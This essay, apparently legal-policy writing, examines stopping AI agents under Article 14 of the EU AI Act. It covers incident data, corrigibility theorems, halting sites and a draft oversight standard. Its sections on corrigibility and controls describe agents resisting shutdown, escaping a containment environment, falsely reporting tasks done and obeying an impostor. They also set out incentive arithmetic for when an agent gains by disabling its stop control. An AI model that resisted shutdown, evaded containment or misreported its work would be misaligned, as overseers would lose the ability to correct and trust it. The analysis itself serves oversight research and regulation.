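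The criticism is still right that authorities depend heavily on firms for information. A rejected applicant who suspects a pattern can complain to the authority under Article 85, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. An applicant who notices that an agent is malfunctioning cannot stop it the way a bystander can stop an escalator.

### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez also tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, as it stood in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. For each incident, the models recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by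 a procedure registered in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from technical cut-offs inside the system. The rest came from infrastructure providers, courts, regulators and companies withdrawing their products.

Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classes 340 as cases in which somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent, because either the technology or the legal authority to use it was missing. Which of the two was missing depended on the kind of harm and system:

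| Stop possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All harms | 506 | 126 |
| Agentic systems only | 5 | 30 |

The headline figure of 80% needs care. The database collects things that went wrong, so a recruiter who quietly halts an agent before it does damage is unlikely to appear in it. The 80% also includes accidents that were over in seconds, because under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. The study uses "possible" broadly, and the models coded no incident as impossible to stop. In one fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. Perez treats this as a stop for which the technology did not yet exist.

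The split between law and technology is even less reliable. One coding rule automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Perez reports that reversing the cases in which this rule settled a disagreement would lower the legal share from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how those cases were reclassified. But Claude cited the same rule in its reasons for 331 of the 506 legal cases, so the result depends on the rule more than Perez's check suggests. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five.

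The 340 cases in which a stop existed but was not used matter most for the AI Act, because a duty to use the stop might have helped where a requirement to build one would not. The number is probably too high, since Perez's rules assign many contested cases to this group. For agents, the study suggests that the problem was instead missing technology, but the evidence is thin. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents.

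Two of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that resisted a stop. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate from, and most of the incidents predate the current generation of agents.

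### Overseers who trust the machine

An overseer has to notice a problem before intervening, and automation bias makes that less likely. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for making the provider responsible, or at least solely responsible, for making people aware of the bias. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload and office habits also affect how far people trust a ranking.

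The provision is also hard to enforce. To prove that bias distorted a decision, an authority would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Automation bias can also weaken the deployer's duty to suspend, because an employer whose recruiters trust the tool will seldom find a reason to consider it risky.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies make matters worse by lending respectability to faulty tools and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposed that agencies be required to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

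The usual response to over-reliance on AI is that better design and training can help. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament acknowledged experiments on over-reliance and called for safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training. Laux and Ruschemeier want future harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers to it. For example, a recruitment tool could hide its score until the recruiter has recorded a view of the applicant.

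The July 2026 amendment removed some of the legal support for training. Companies now need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) is stricter and still requires overseers to be competent and trained.

The reply is fair, because Green's evidence counts against relying on untested oversight but doesn't show that all oversight must fail. But design and training of this kind only make the recruiter more likely to notice the problem and press stop. They don't help if the agent then carries on, so duties on people can't replace a requirement that the system respond.

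### Fines and compensation

Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider that sells a system without a working stop, or a deployer that fails to suspend use when required, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. In 2026 the European Union extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. A small mid-cap provider with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million. Member states may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

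For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with a decision. This is probably more useful than a single fine against a company that is slow to switch off a system.

Fines don't compensate anyone. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make civil claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in February 2025. That leaves the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. Bauer notes that the directive gives claimants rights to disclosure and rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

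A system that keeps running after a stop command could well count as defective. The Directive covers software, and it treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose an operator tries to stop the AI controller at a waterworks, the controller keeps pumping, and a burst main floods a family's home. People are surely entitled to expect that a stop control on such a system works. Once Article 14 applies, the family could also argue that the controller breached it. The Directive presumes a defect where a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage that occurred, although the manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption.

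The family would still need evidence. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the record of the failed stop may be deleted if a claimant waits longer.

The rejected job applicants are in a weaker position. The Directive provides compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough by itself. An applicant whom the agent rejected after the recruiter pressed stop would have to rely on other law, such as employment discrimination rules. The failed stop might be useful evidence, but it would not itself breach those rules.

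## Stopping an AI agent in a safe state

Suppose the recruiter does press stop, at 11 a.m., halfway through a run of 800 applications due by Friday. Whenever the agent rejects someone, it changes that person's record in the employer's database to "rejected" and passes an email to a mail service, which sends emails in batches. When the recruiter presses stop, the agent has rejected 400 people, and the mail service has sent 250 of the emails and still holds the other 150. The database deletes rejected applicants' CVs every night.

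The effect of the stop button depends on what the vendor has connected it to, and the parts of the agent run in several places. A model company runs the language model on its own servers. The vendor's program runs on a rented cloud server, calls the model, and holds the passwords to the mail account and the database. The model only produces requests, and the program carries them out.

### Six places to halt one agent

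Perez lists six sites at which somebody can halt such a system. For the recruitment agent, they work out roughly as follows.

| Site | Who controls it | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model company | New scores and new draft emails | The program can still carry out requests it has already received |
| Interfaces to tools | Employer | The agent's use of the mail account and the database | The program may retry, or find another route such as the messaging function of the applicant portal |
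| The program's server | Vendor or cloud company | The program | Somebody, or another program, can start it again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model company | Answers to the program's requests | The program keeps running, with earlier requests still outstanding |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator, in principle | Whatever runs on them | Anything that runs on other machines |
| Power supply | Data centre or utility | All equipment on that supply | Anything on another supply; the logs may be damaged |

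In every row, the 250 delivered emails and the 400 changed records stay as they are. The mail service can still send the 150 waiting emails without the agent, so somebody with access to it has to delete them before the next batch goes out.

The order of the steps therefore matters. If the vendor shuts down the program first, the emails go out while the employer is still looking for someone who can empty the queue. It would be better to freeze outgoing mail, then cut off the agent's access to the database, then shut down the program, and to suspend the nightly deletion before evening. Perez compares this to chemical plants, which operators shut down in a fixed sequence because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. But a plant has one operator, whereas here the employer controls the mail and the database, the vendor controls the program, and the model company controls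 the model.

The last two sites, the processors and the power supply, are of little use to a recruiter because cutting off either would also cut off other customers. A sudden loss of power could also destroy the records of whom the agent had rejected. Perez describes a proposal by some hardware researchers for chips that stop by default unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation. The same idea can work on a smaller scale with passwords. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends giving an agent credentials only for the specific action it is about to perform. If the recruitment agent needed a new credential for each batch of rejections, nobody would have to find a long-lived password to stop it.

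Perez found no law in force that addresses the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none that provides for a halt at several sites at once. This is a smaller gap in Article 14 than it sounds, because the article requires that an overseer be able to interrupt the system but lets the provider choose where the interruption happens. However, the provider controls only some of the places where the system could be interrupted. Article 25(4) helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its tools, services and components on the technical access and assistance it needs to comply with the Act. Perez objects that the provision doesn't mention stopping, but a vendor that cannot meet Article 14 without the model company's help could reasonably argue that the agreement has to cover that help. This argument doesn't extend to a mail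 service that the employer chose for itself.

Even six sites may be too few. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez notes that this channel was another place to interrupt them and that none of the surveyed laws addresses it. An employer that runs ten copies of a recruitment agent with a shared task list could have the same problem on a small scale, since another copy may pick up the work of the one that stopped.

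### What counts as safe

The stop clause in Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state", which the Act never defines. A lathe is in a safe state once it stops turning, because it can no longer injure anyone. The recruitment agent, however, can stop completely while its work continues in other people's inboxes. Perez observes that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which sites somebody stopped and what they preserved at each step.

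At 11 a.m. the recruiter might want any of three things. The first is to freeze everything. That leaves 150 people marked "rejected" who have had no email, and the nightly deletion will remove their CVs unless someone remembers it. The second is to let the agent finish what it has started, so that each record matches an email. A database engineer might call this the safe option because it leaves no half-completed transactions, but it sends the 150 rejections the recruiter was trying to prevent. The third is to reverse the rejections by changing the 400 records to "under review", emptying the queue and writing to the 250 people who have already heard. This protects the applicants best, but it takes a lot of work after the stop, and the obvious candidate to do that work quickly is the agent whose judgement the recruiter no longer trusts.

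Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reading that puts tidy records ahead of the applicants' interests would be hard to defend. A sensible minimum for this agent would be that no more rejections go out, no other program acts on the disputed records, and the logs still show where each applicant stands. A separate, much simpler program could then restore the records once a person has checked them. The Act does not specify any of this, so the provider has to work it out for its own system, and the answer would be different for a payments agent or a hospital scheduling agent.

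*Regulating AI Agents* doubts that a safe state will always exist. It argues that a rollback needs a clearly defined state to which the system can return, and that an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none. The 250 people who have read their rejection are an example, since a second email can apologise, but some of them may have accepted another job in the meantime. However, the stop clause requires a safe halt, and restoring an earlier state is closer to the overseer's separate power to reverse an output. An agent can stop without causing further harm even when nobody can restore what it changed.

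Stopping an agent isn't always enough to make the situation safe. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to regain capacity. A stop function could therefore satisfy the full wording of Article 14 while the country still needed another source of water.

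### A working control and a willing agent

So far the agent has done nothing to prevent the stop. If the 150 emails went out, it was because of how the vendor and the employer had connected the parts. An agent that tries to keep going is a different problem, but the two are easy to confuse because in both cases rejections continue after the recruiter presses the button.

*Human Control* (2023) separates them in a formal model of shutdown. The agent makes a first decision, the human gives or withholds an instruction to shut down, and the agent then decides whether to obey. The shutdown happens or doesn't, and the human is better or worse off as a result. In the recruitment example, the first decision could be what the agent shows on the dashboard, which affects whether the recruiter presses stop. The second is whether the agent winds down its work when the command arrives.

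An agent's obedience and the shutdown itself can each fail without the other. An agent can obey a stop order while the mail service keeps sending emails. An agent that resists can still be stopped, for example if it tries to start a second run after the employer has cancelled its password. Corrigibility concerns only the agent's conduct. A corrigible AI does not resist correction, change or shutdown by the people entitled to order it, whether or not the order takes effect.

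A little arithmetic shows why an agent might resist without any wish to survive. Suppose it receives a reward R for filling the vacancy and nothing otherwise. A stop will come with probability p, and the agent can prevent it at a cost c. If it leaves the control alone, it can expect (1 − p)R. If it disables the control, it gets R − c. Disabling the control is better when

R − c > (1 − p)R, which simplifies to pR > c.

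Suppose the reward is 100 and the chance of a stop is 5%, so the agent's expected loss from being stopped, pR, is 5. If disabling the control carries a penalty of 2, the agent gains 3 by doing it. If the penalty is 8, the agent does better to leave the control alone. But if the reward is 1,000, pR is 50 and a penalty of 8 no longer deters it. A conscientious recruiter who uses the button often therefore gives the agent more reason to disable it than a careless one who rarely does.

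Designers can raise c with outside controls, ideally to the point where the agent cannot prevent the stop whatever it does. A penalty for tampering also raises c, but a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty, which is why the proof by Benavoli and colleagues uses an infinite one.

A third approach is to reward the agent for being stopped. If it receives K when a stop comes, its gain from preventing the stop becomes p(R − K) − c. With K equal to R, this is −c, so the agent has no reason to avoid the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which discusses this idea under the name utility indifference, finds it brittle. The agent leaves the button alone only while c is positive. If removing the control brings even a slight benefit, such as freeing its computing resources for other uses, the agent will remove it. Setting K above R as a safety margin gives the agent a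 reason to seek a stop. The recruitment agent, for example, could reject everyone to get the recruiter to press the button.

All this assumes an agent that maximises an expected reward and has some idea of p and c. It isn't clear how well that describes agents built on language models. Language models have interfered with shutdown in some controlled tests, though Perez cautions that such tests show only that the behaviour is possible, not how common it is.

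### What the theorems prove

Three results come up again and again in discussions of corrigibility. Each is narrower than its reputation.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to build an agent that learns by trial and error and neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. While someone is pressing an interrupt button, a different policy takes over the agent's actions at time t with probability θ_t. This probability stays below 1 at first so that the agent can still learn from uninterrupted experience, and rises towards 1 so that the agent eventually responds every time. The agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns under these interruptions is, in the long run, still the one that would be best without them.

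Whether interruptions distort what an agent learns depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning avoids this problem, provided that the agent explores enough. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so the estimate doesn't change when the button forces a different one. Sarsa, another algorithm, learns from the actions that actually followed, including the forced ones. If the recruiter keeps interrupting a Sarsa agent when it reaches applicants with employment gaps, the agent may learn to avoid those applicants. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods also have this problem, although a simple modification sometimes fixes it. This limitation is significant because developers commonly use these methods to train language models.

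The result also depends on the interruption replacing the agent's action with another one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a test environment in which the interruption instead holds the agent in place. A square on the agent's route has a 50% chance of stopping it, and the agent earns the most by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. An ordinary stop button looks more like this kind of interruption, since it ends the run and forfeits the reward.

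*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to satisfy a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The paper proves that if the human is rational, a robot with this kind of uncertainty has a positive incentive to leave the decision to the human.

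Suppose the recruitment agent thinks a batch of rejections has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the recruiter and a 40% chance of doing 10 worth of harm. Sending the batch without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent asks and the recruiter always decides correctly, the batch goes out only when it is good, so asking has an expected value of 6.

Suppose the recruiter sometimes decides wrongly, with error rate e. Asking is then worth 6 − 10e, and the agent does better to act alone once e exceeds 40%. An agent that is 95% sure the batch is good should act alone once the recruiter errs more than 5% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance. A robot that is too certain, and knows the human is irrational, has less incentive to let the human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain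 defers so often that it is of little use.

The result depends on the robot aiming to benefit the human. An agent whose objective is to fill the vacancy by Friday has no particular reason to treat the recruiter pressing the button as information about what its objective should be.

Thornley (2024) proved the most pessimistic results, which concern agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under conditions that look modest, such agents will often try to prevent the press, or in some cases to cause it, even at some loss to themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out these conditions. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It also satisfies a weakened form of the independence axiom, a standard rule about preferences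 between gambles, and it plans by reasoning backwards from its final choices. Finally, it cares only about the prospects its choices lead to, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

The assumption about tampering is a natural one to question, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that some responses to Thornley reject it. People often care about how they got a result as well as the result itself, and designers could try to build an agent that counts tampering as bad in its own right. But the agent would then have to weigh that badness against its task, so its choice would still depend on the size of the penalty, c. Thornley also found that the qualities that make an agent useful, such as caring which of two outcomes it gets and being patient about distant rewards, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button. Thornley leaves open whether the actual penalty for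 interfering can always be raised enough to outweigh that incentive.

Some philosophers think arguments of this kind prove less about real systems than they appear to. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a related argument by Turner and colleagues, who looked at what happens under most variations of an agent's values and inferred that agents tend to avoid shutdown. The paper argues that we can learn little about a particular agent's behaviour from what holds under most variations, and that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. The first point is fair, since developers don't pick an agent's values at random, but it does little to reassure a regulator unless somebody can show which values the developers actually produced.

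### An agent that obeys anyone

An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. This agent would do very well on the tests in the previous pages, because it didn't resist and the command took effect at once.

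The recruitment agent would be an easy target because it reads documents written by strangers. A rejected applicant could reply to the email, posing as the head of personnel, and order the agent to halt and reinstate one candidate. This is why the definition of corrigibility refers to people who are entitled to correct the system. Perez argues that a system must authenticate stop commands and also verify that the sender has the authority to give that particular command. Both checks should run independently of the agent, and the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

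Strict authentication can also prevent people from stopping an agent in an emergency. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. It seems right for the oven to have a stop button that anyone can press, as an escalator does.

One way to reconcile the two cases is to set a lower bar for pausing an agent than for doing anything more. Most of the damage in the display-name case came from deleting files and transferring rights, neither of which was necessary to stop the agent. If stopping the recruitment agent only pauses its work, an impostor can cause a delay but can't destroy records or change a decision. The vendor could then let every member of the recruitment team pause the agent, but let only the named overseer restart it, delete data or reverse decisions. This wouldn't suit a system for which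 even a short pause is dangerous, such as the controller at a waterworks.

### Whether to regulate the agent or its surroundings

If an agent may resist being stopped, a law can try to make it less inclined to resist, or it can require outside controls that work even if it does. Most of the legal writers favour outside controls.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that oversight has to take the form of external constraints, because training may lead a language model to evade oversight even when its instructions clearly forbid this. The model may learn evasion from the many examples in its training data of people and organisations evading oversight, or from further training that happened to reward it. An agent that summarises emails, for instance, should have a connection that can read the inbox but has no function for sending or deleting. Perez likewise wants the law to rely on external layers.

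*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) usefully explains what each kind of control can do. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a vendor in this field, so they have some interest in the answer. Instructions make a bad action less likely but do not block it if the agent attempts it. Access control does block it, since an agent without permission to send email cannot send email. However, access control usually ignores what the agent did earlier. An agent that may both read a confidential database and send email can leak the data, and its permissions are the same whether it leaks the data or uses both tools innocently.

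This is a weakness for the recruitment agent, which needs permission to change records and write to applicants to do its job. No list of permissions can allow an honest entry of "withdrawn by applicant" while blocking a false one. Kaptein and colleagues propose a separate layer that checks each action in light of all previous ones. It might, for example, refuse to record a withdrawal unless a message from the applicant had come in first. Their framework is conceptual and they report no experiments, so it is unknown how well it would work on a long and varied run.

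Such gaps are a reason to care about the agent's disposition. Outside controls cover only the routes that somebody thought of, and the agents in the July 2026 incident found a way out of OpenAI's containment environment. Any gap is less dangerous if the agent isn't looking for a way out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore call for agents that are uncertain about their own objectives. Perez also describes a stranger proposal by Vincent Conitzer, to build an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. An agent too weak to achieve this settles for useful work, whereas one capable enough to defeat its containment uses that capability to shut itself down. The scheme would act as a safety valve only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which no engineer can guarantee.

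An agent's disposition is hard to regulate by law. It comes mostly from the model, which the provider may have bought from somebody else, and the theorems suggest that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. Outside controls are easier to check. For example, a test can show whether cancelling a password cuts off the agent's access to a database. It therefore seems right to make outside controls the legal minimum and to let the agent's disposition determine how strong they must be. A recruitment agent with a known tendency to reroute its work, for example, needs more than one such control.

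### Does Article 14 ask for the impossible?

*Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume, as Article 14(4) does, that people can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that halting and reversing its actions is technically feasible. Following agents is even harder when several of them interact. A kill switch triggered by particular events works only if somebody can specify those events beforehand, which is difficult for an agent in unfamiliar situations. Close oversight also removes much of the autonomy people buy agents for.

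*AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that the overseer may be misinformed about what an agent has done. It cites tests in which deployed agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. It also raises concerns about agents whose behaviour drifts after the sale, as they accumulate memory and find new ways to combine their tools. The paper argues that if the provider of a high-risk agent cannot trace such drift, the agent cannot meet the requirements on oversight, accuracy and logging, and the provider is not allowed to put it on the EU market.

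The objection to kill switches applies less to Article 14 than to automatic shutdown in general, because the stop clause gives the decision to a person, who can press the button for a reason nobody foresaw. But that person first has to notice a problem, and by 11 a.m. 250 rejections had been delivered without our recruiter noticing.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* accepts the diagnosis and argues that much of the oversight can happen before the agent starts. The responsible person writes an agenda that sets out the rules, values and limits under which the agent will work, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. After the run, the person checks the logs against the agenda and revises it for the next one. The paper draws on research into automated plants, where supervisors also do most of their useful work by planning beforehand and learning afterwards, because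 people are bad at watching a process that rarely requires intervention.

An agenda for the recruitment agent might forbid rejecting anyone because of an employment gap, hold every rejection for 24 hours before it goes out, and require the agent to pause once it has rejected 20 people with gaps. With the waiting period alone, none of that morning's emails would have gone out before the recruiter stopped the agent at 11 a.m. Nothing would have been irreversible, and it would have been easy to decide what counted as a safe state. The best argument for planning ahead is probably that it reduces what the stop has to achieve.

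The paper maps its conditions onto Article 14(4). People must be able to inspect what the agent did, which serves the duty to monitor, and the agenda must express reasons, which helps people interpret the agent's output. People must also be able to modify the agenda. This ability and outside containment, such as tripwires, support the powers to override and to stop. The paper acknowledges that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can produce the paperwork of control without any actual control. An agenda's tripwires, like an automatic kill switch, also cover only what somebody anticipated.

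The paper defends oversight but argues that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires these conditions, such agents should not be deployed until they can meet them. The record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet a demanding version of the conditions. Waiting may be too sweeping a requirement for an agent with a narrow job. A 24-hour delay and a counter that pauses the run are ordinary software, and both can operate outside the agent without its cooperation. But the advice to wait is hard to fault for an agent that must interpret an employer's values across thousands of unforeseen situations.

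## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly or how reliably a system has to stop, or what counts as a safe state. The legislators left such details open on purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the draft of a related standard, explains that an essential requirement in EU product law names a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with, but not the technical solution. A committee of experts is working out the solution for human oversight in a draft standard, prEN 18229-3.

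### How a standard acquires legal force

The process begins when the Commission issues a standardisation request. For the AI Act, it sent one to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. The current version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers standards in ten areas, including human oversight. It replaced a 2023 request that predated the Act's final text.

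The part on human oversight is two sentences long and calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. An earlier passage refers the reader to this part for requirements specific to particular sectors, but this part contains none. The part on accuracy, by comparison, defines the term and lists what providers must measure and declare. The Commission left almost every choice about oversight to the drafters.

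The conditions that apply to all ten areas are more helpful. Drafters must fully consider the Act's recitals, including Recital 73, which says a system should be responsive to its human operator. The recital isn't binding, but a standard can turn it into a requirement that engineers can build and test. Where applicable, standards must also include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. They must reflect the state of the art, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. This limit gives the committee a legitimate reason to concentrate on external controls rather than on an agent's disposition to accept correction.

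The drafting committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but don't draft. When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication. The Commission then reviews the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

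Only the citation creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to an authority that doubts a system conforms. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that manufacturers relying on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant". This is too strong, because an authority can still rebut the presumption.

The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it doesn't cover. Suppose a standard required only routine tests of the stop button, and its annex listed them as covering the stop clause in Article 14. An agent that ignored the button only when stopping would keep it from finishing its task could pass these tests, and its vendor could then benefit from the presumption. An authority could still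 act, but only after discovering the pattern. If the annex instead listed this kind of failure as outside the standard, the vendor would have to show by other means that the stop button worked.

### The shortened procedure

In October 2025, after the committee had missed the August deadline, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures intended to make the standards available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls the package exceptional. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and circulate them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the formal vote could be skipped, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

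CEN-CENELEC didn't name the six drafts, but the one covering oversight was probably among them. That draft, prEN 18229-1, then also covered logging and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists it among six core drafts that had not reached the enquiry stage in early 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave 23 January 2026 as the expected start of the enquiry. The committee later moved oversight to a third part, which the Serbian standards body, ISS, registered in March as "Transparency and human oversight" (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By August, human oversight had its own draft.

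According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026 and the enquiry there ran until 7 October. No result appears to be public yet. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page for the draft, lists four comments but doesn't show their text.

If the shortened procedure applies, a good objection could come too late to change the first edition. For example, if a commenter pointed out that the draft had no test for an agent that restarts itself, the committee could agree and still publish the standard without one. Providers could then rely on that edition until the next one appeared, unless the Commission refused to cite it or excluded the part in question.

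The enquiry on the quality management standard closed on 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. At the same pace, the oversight standard would reach the Official Journal in early July 2027, about five months before Article 14 begins to apply to the listed uses. That would leave a vendor little time to redesign a stop function, although the vendor could start from the draft. The 2025 request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it.

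### What the draft's headings cover

DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which shows the subjects the drafters treated separately but not what the draft requires. According to BSI, the draft contains both requirements and guidance, and is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a heading in the table of contents could introduce either.

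| Part of Article 14 | Related headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system, 14(4)(a) | "Continuous monitoring measures" |
| Automation bias, 14(4)(b) | "Awareness of automation bias"; "Testing for automation bias" |
| Interpret the output, 14(4)(c) | "Output interpretation support for designated persons"; "Training material for designated persons" |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, 14(4)(d) | "Disregard"; "Override"; "Reverse" |
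| Decide not to use the system, 14(4)(d) | No separate heading |
| Intervene or interrupt, 14(4)(e) | "Safe state transition"; "Alert-triggered intervention measures" |
| Measures for the deployer, 14(3)(b) | "Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation"; "Limitations on residual risk"; "Specifications for deployer-implemented notifications" |
| Two-person check of biometric matches, 14(5) | Five headings on remote biometric identification |

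The headings for disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition are all under "Functional requirements for designated person intervention functions". In engineering, a functional requirement states what a product must do, and "designated person" seems to be the draft's term for the overseer. The title therefore describes these powers as functions of the system, which fits the reading of Article 14 as a duty on the system. A provider would struggle to meet a functional requirement for "reverse" by training the recruiter.

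The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards call for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on a company's competence or resources, for reproducible tests, and for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. ETUC reports that in November 2025 the Commission said it would check every requested standard against these criteria before the standard's enquiry. The Commission had already asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft. The oversight draft has a clause headed "Manual reviewer competency requirements", which seems to conflict with the first criterion, although the committee could leave that clause out of the annex that claims coverage of the Act.

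The contents page gives less sign that the draft covers systems that work against their controls. No heading mentions resistance to a stop, restarting after one, or limits that the system cannot override, although Recital 73 mentions such limits. The text may still cover these topics, but it has little space for them, because "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition" all begin on the same page and the part on biometric identification starts on the next. That part runs to about three pages and includes the heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which is the clearest reference in the contents to something the system itself must not let through.

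### What the headings leave open

Two headings about speed, "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", come under risk management, so the drafters seem to treat speed as part of a system's risks. With the recruitment agent, the recruiter has to react before the mail service sends the next batch. If the service sends a batch every ten minutes, an alert that reaches the recruiter after fifteen minutes is too late for the next one.

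A clause on infeasibility could require a substitute where nobody can react in time, such as a delay before emails go out or a limit on how many the agent may send. It could instead excuse the provider from offering any way to intervene. Article 14's general requirement of effective oversight has no feasibility exception, so a clause that excused the provider would go further than the Act allows, and the Commission would have good reason not to cite it.

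The draft also divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If a provider may choose just one, it could choose retrospective review, which can't stop a rejection before it goes out. The intervention functions appear under a separate heading, so they may apply whichever category the provider chooses. But they could equally apply only where the risk assessment calls for them.

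The headings on measures left to the deployer refer to conditions and to limitations on residual risk, which suggests that a provider can't leave everything to the deployer. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, describes Article 14 as setting design duties for providers and operational duties for deployers. This is slightly imprecise, because deployers' duties come mainly from Article 26. The distinction matters because a standard aimed mainly at providers can specify what they must tell deployers to do, but it can't make deployers do it.

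The draft has a heading called "Testing for automation bias", and such tests may answer part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism. Real decisions often have no agreed right answer, but a tester can choose cases that do. A vendor could give recruiters a hundred applications, have the tool misjudge ten of them in obvious ways, and count how many mistakes the recruiters catch. But no other heading in the draft contains the word "testing", and this one concerns the person overseeing the system. Tests of the stop function could still appear in the text on intervention functions or in another standard. Without them, a vendor might have better evidence about how closely recruiters pay attention than about what happens when they press stop.

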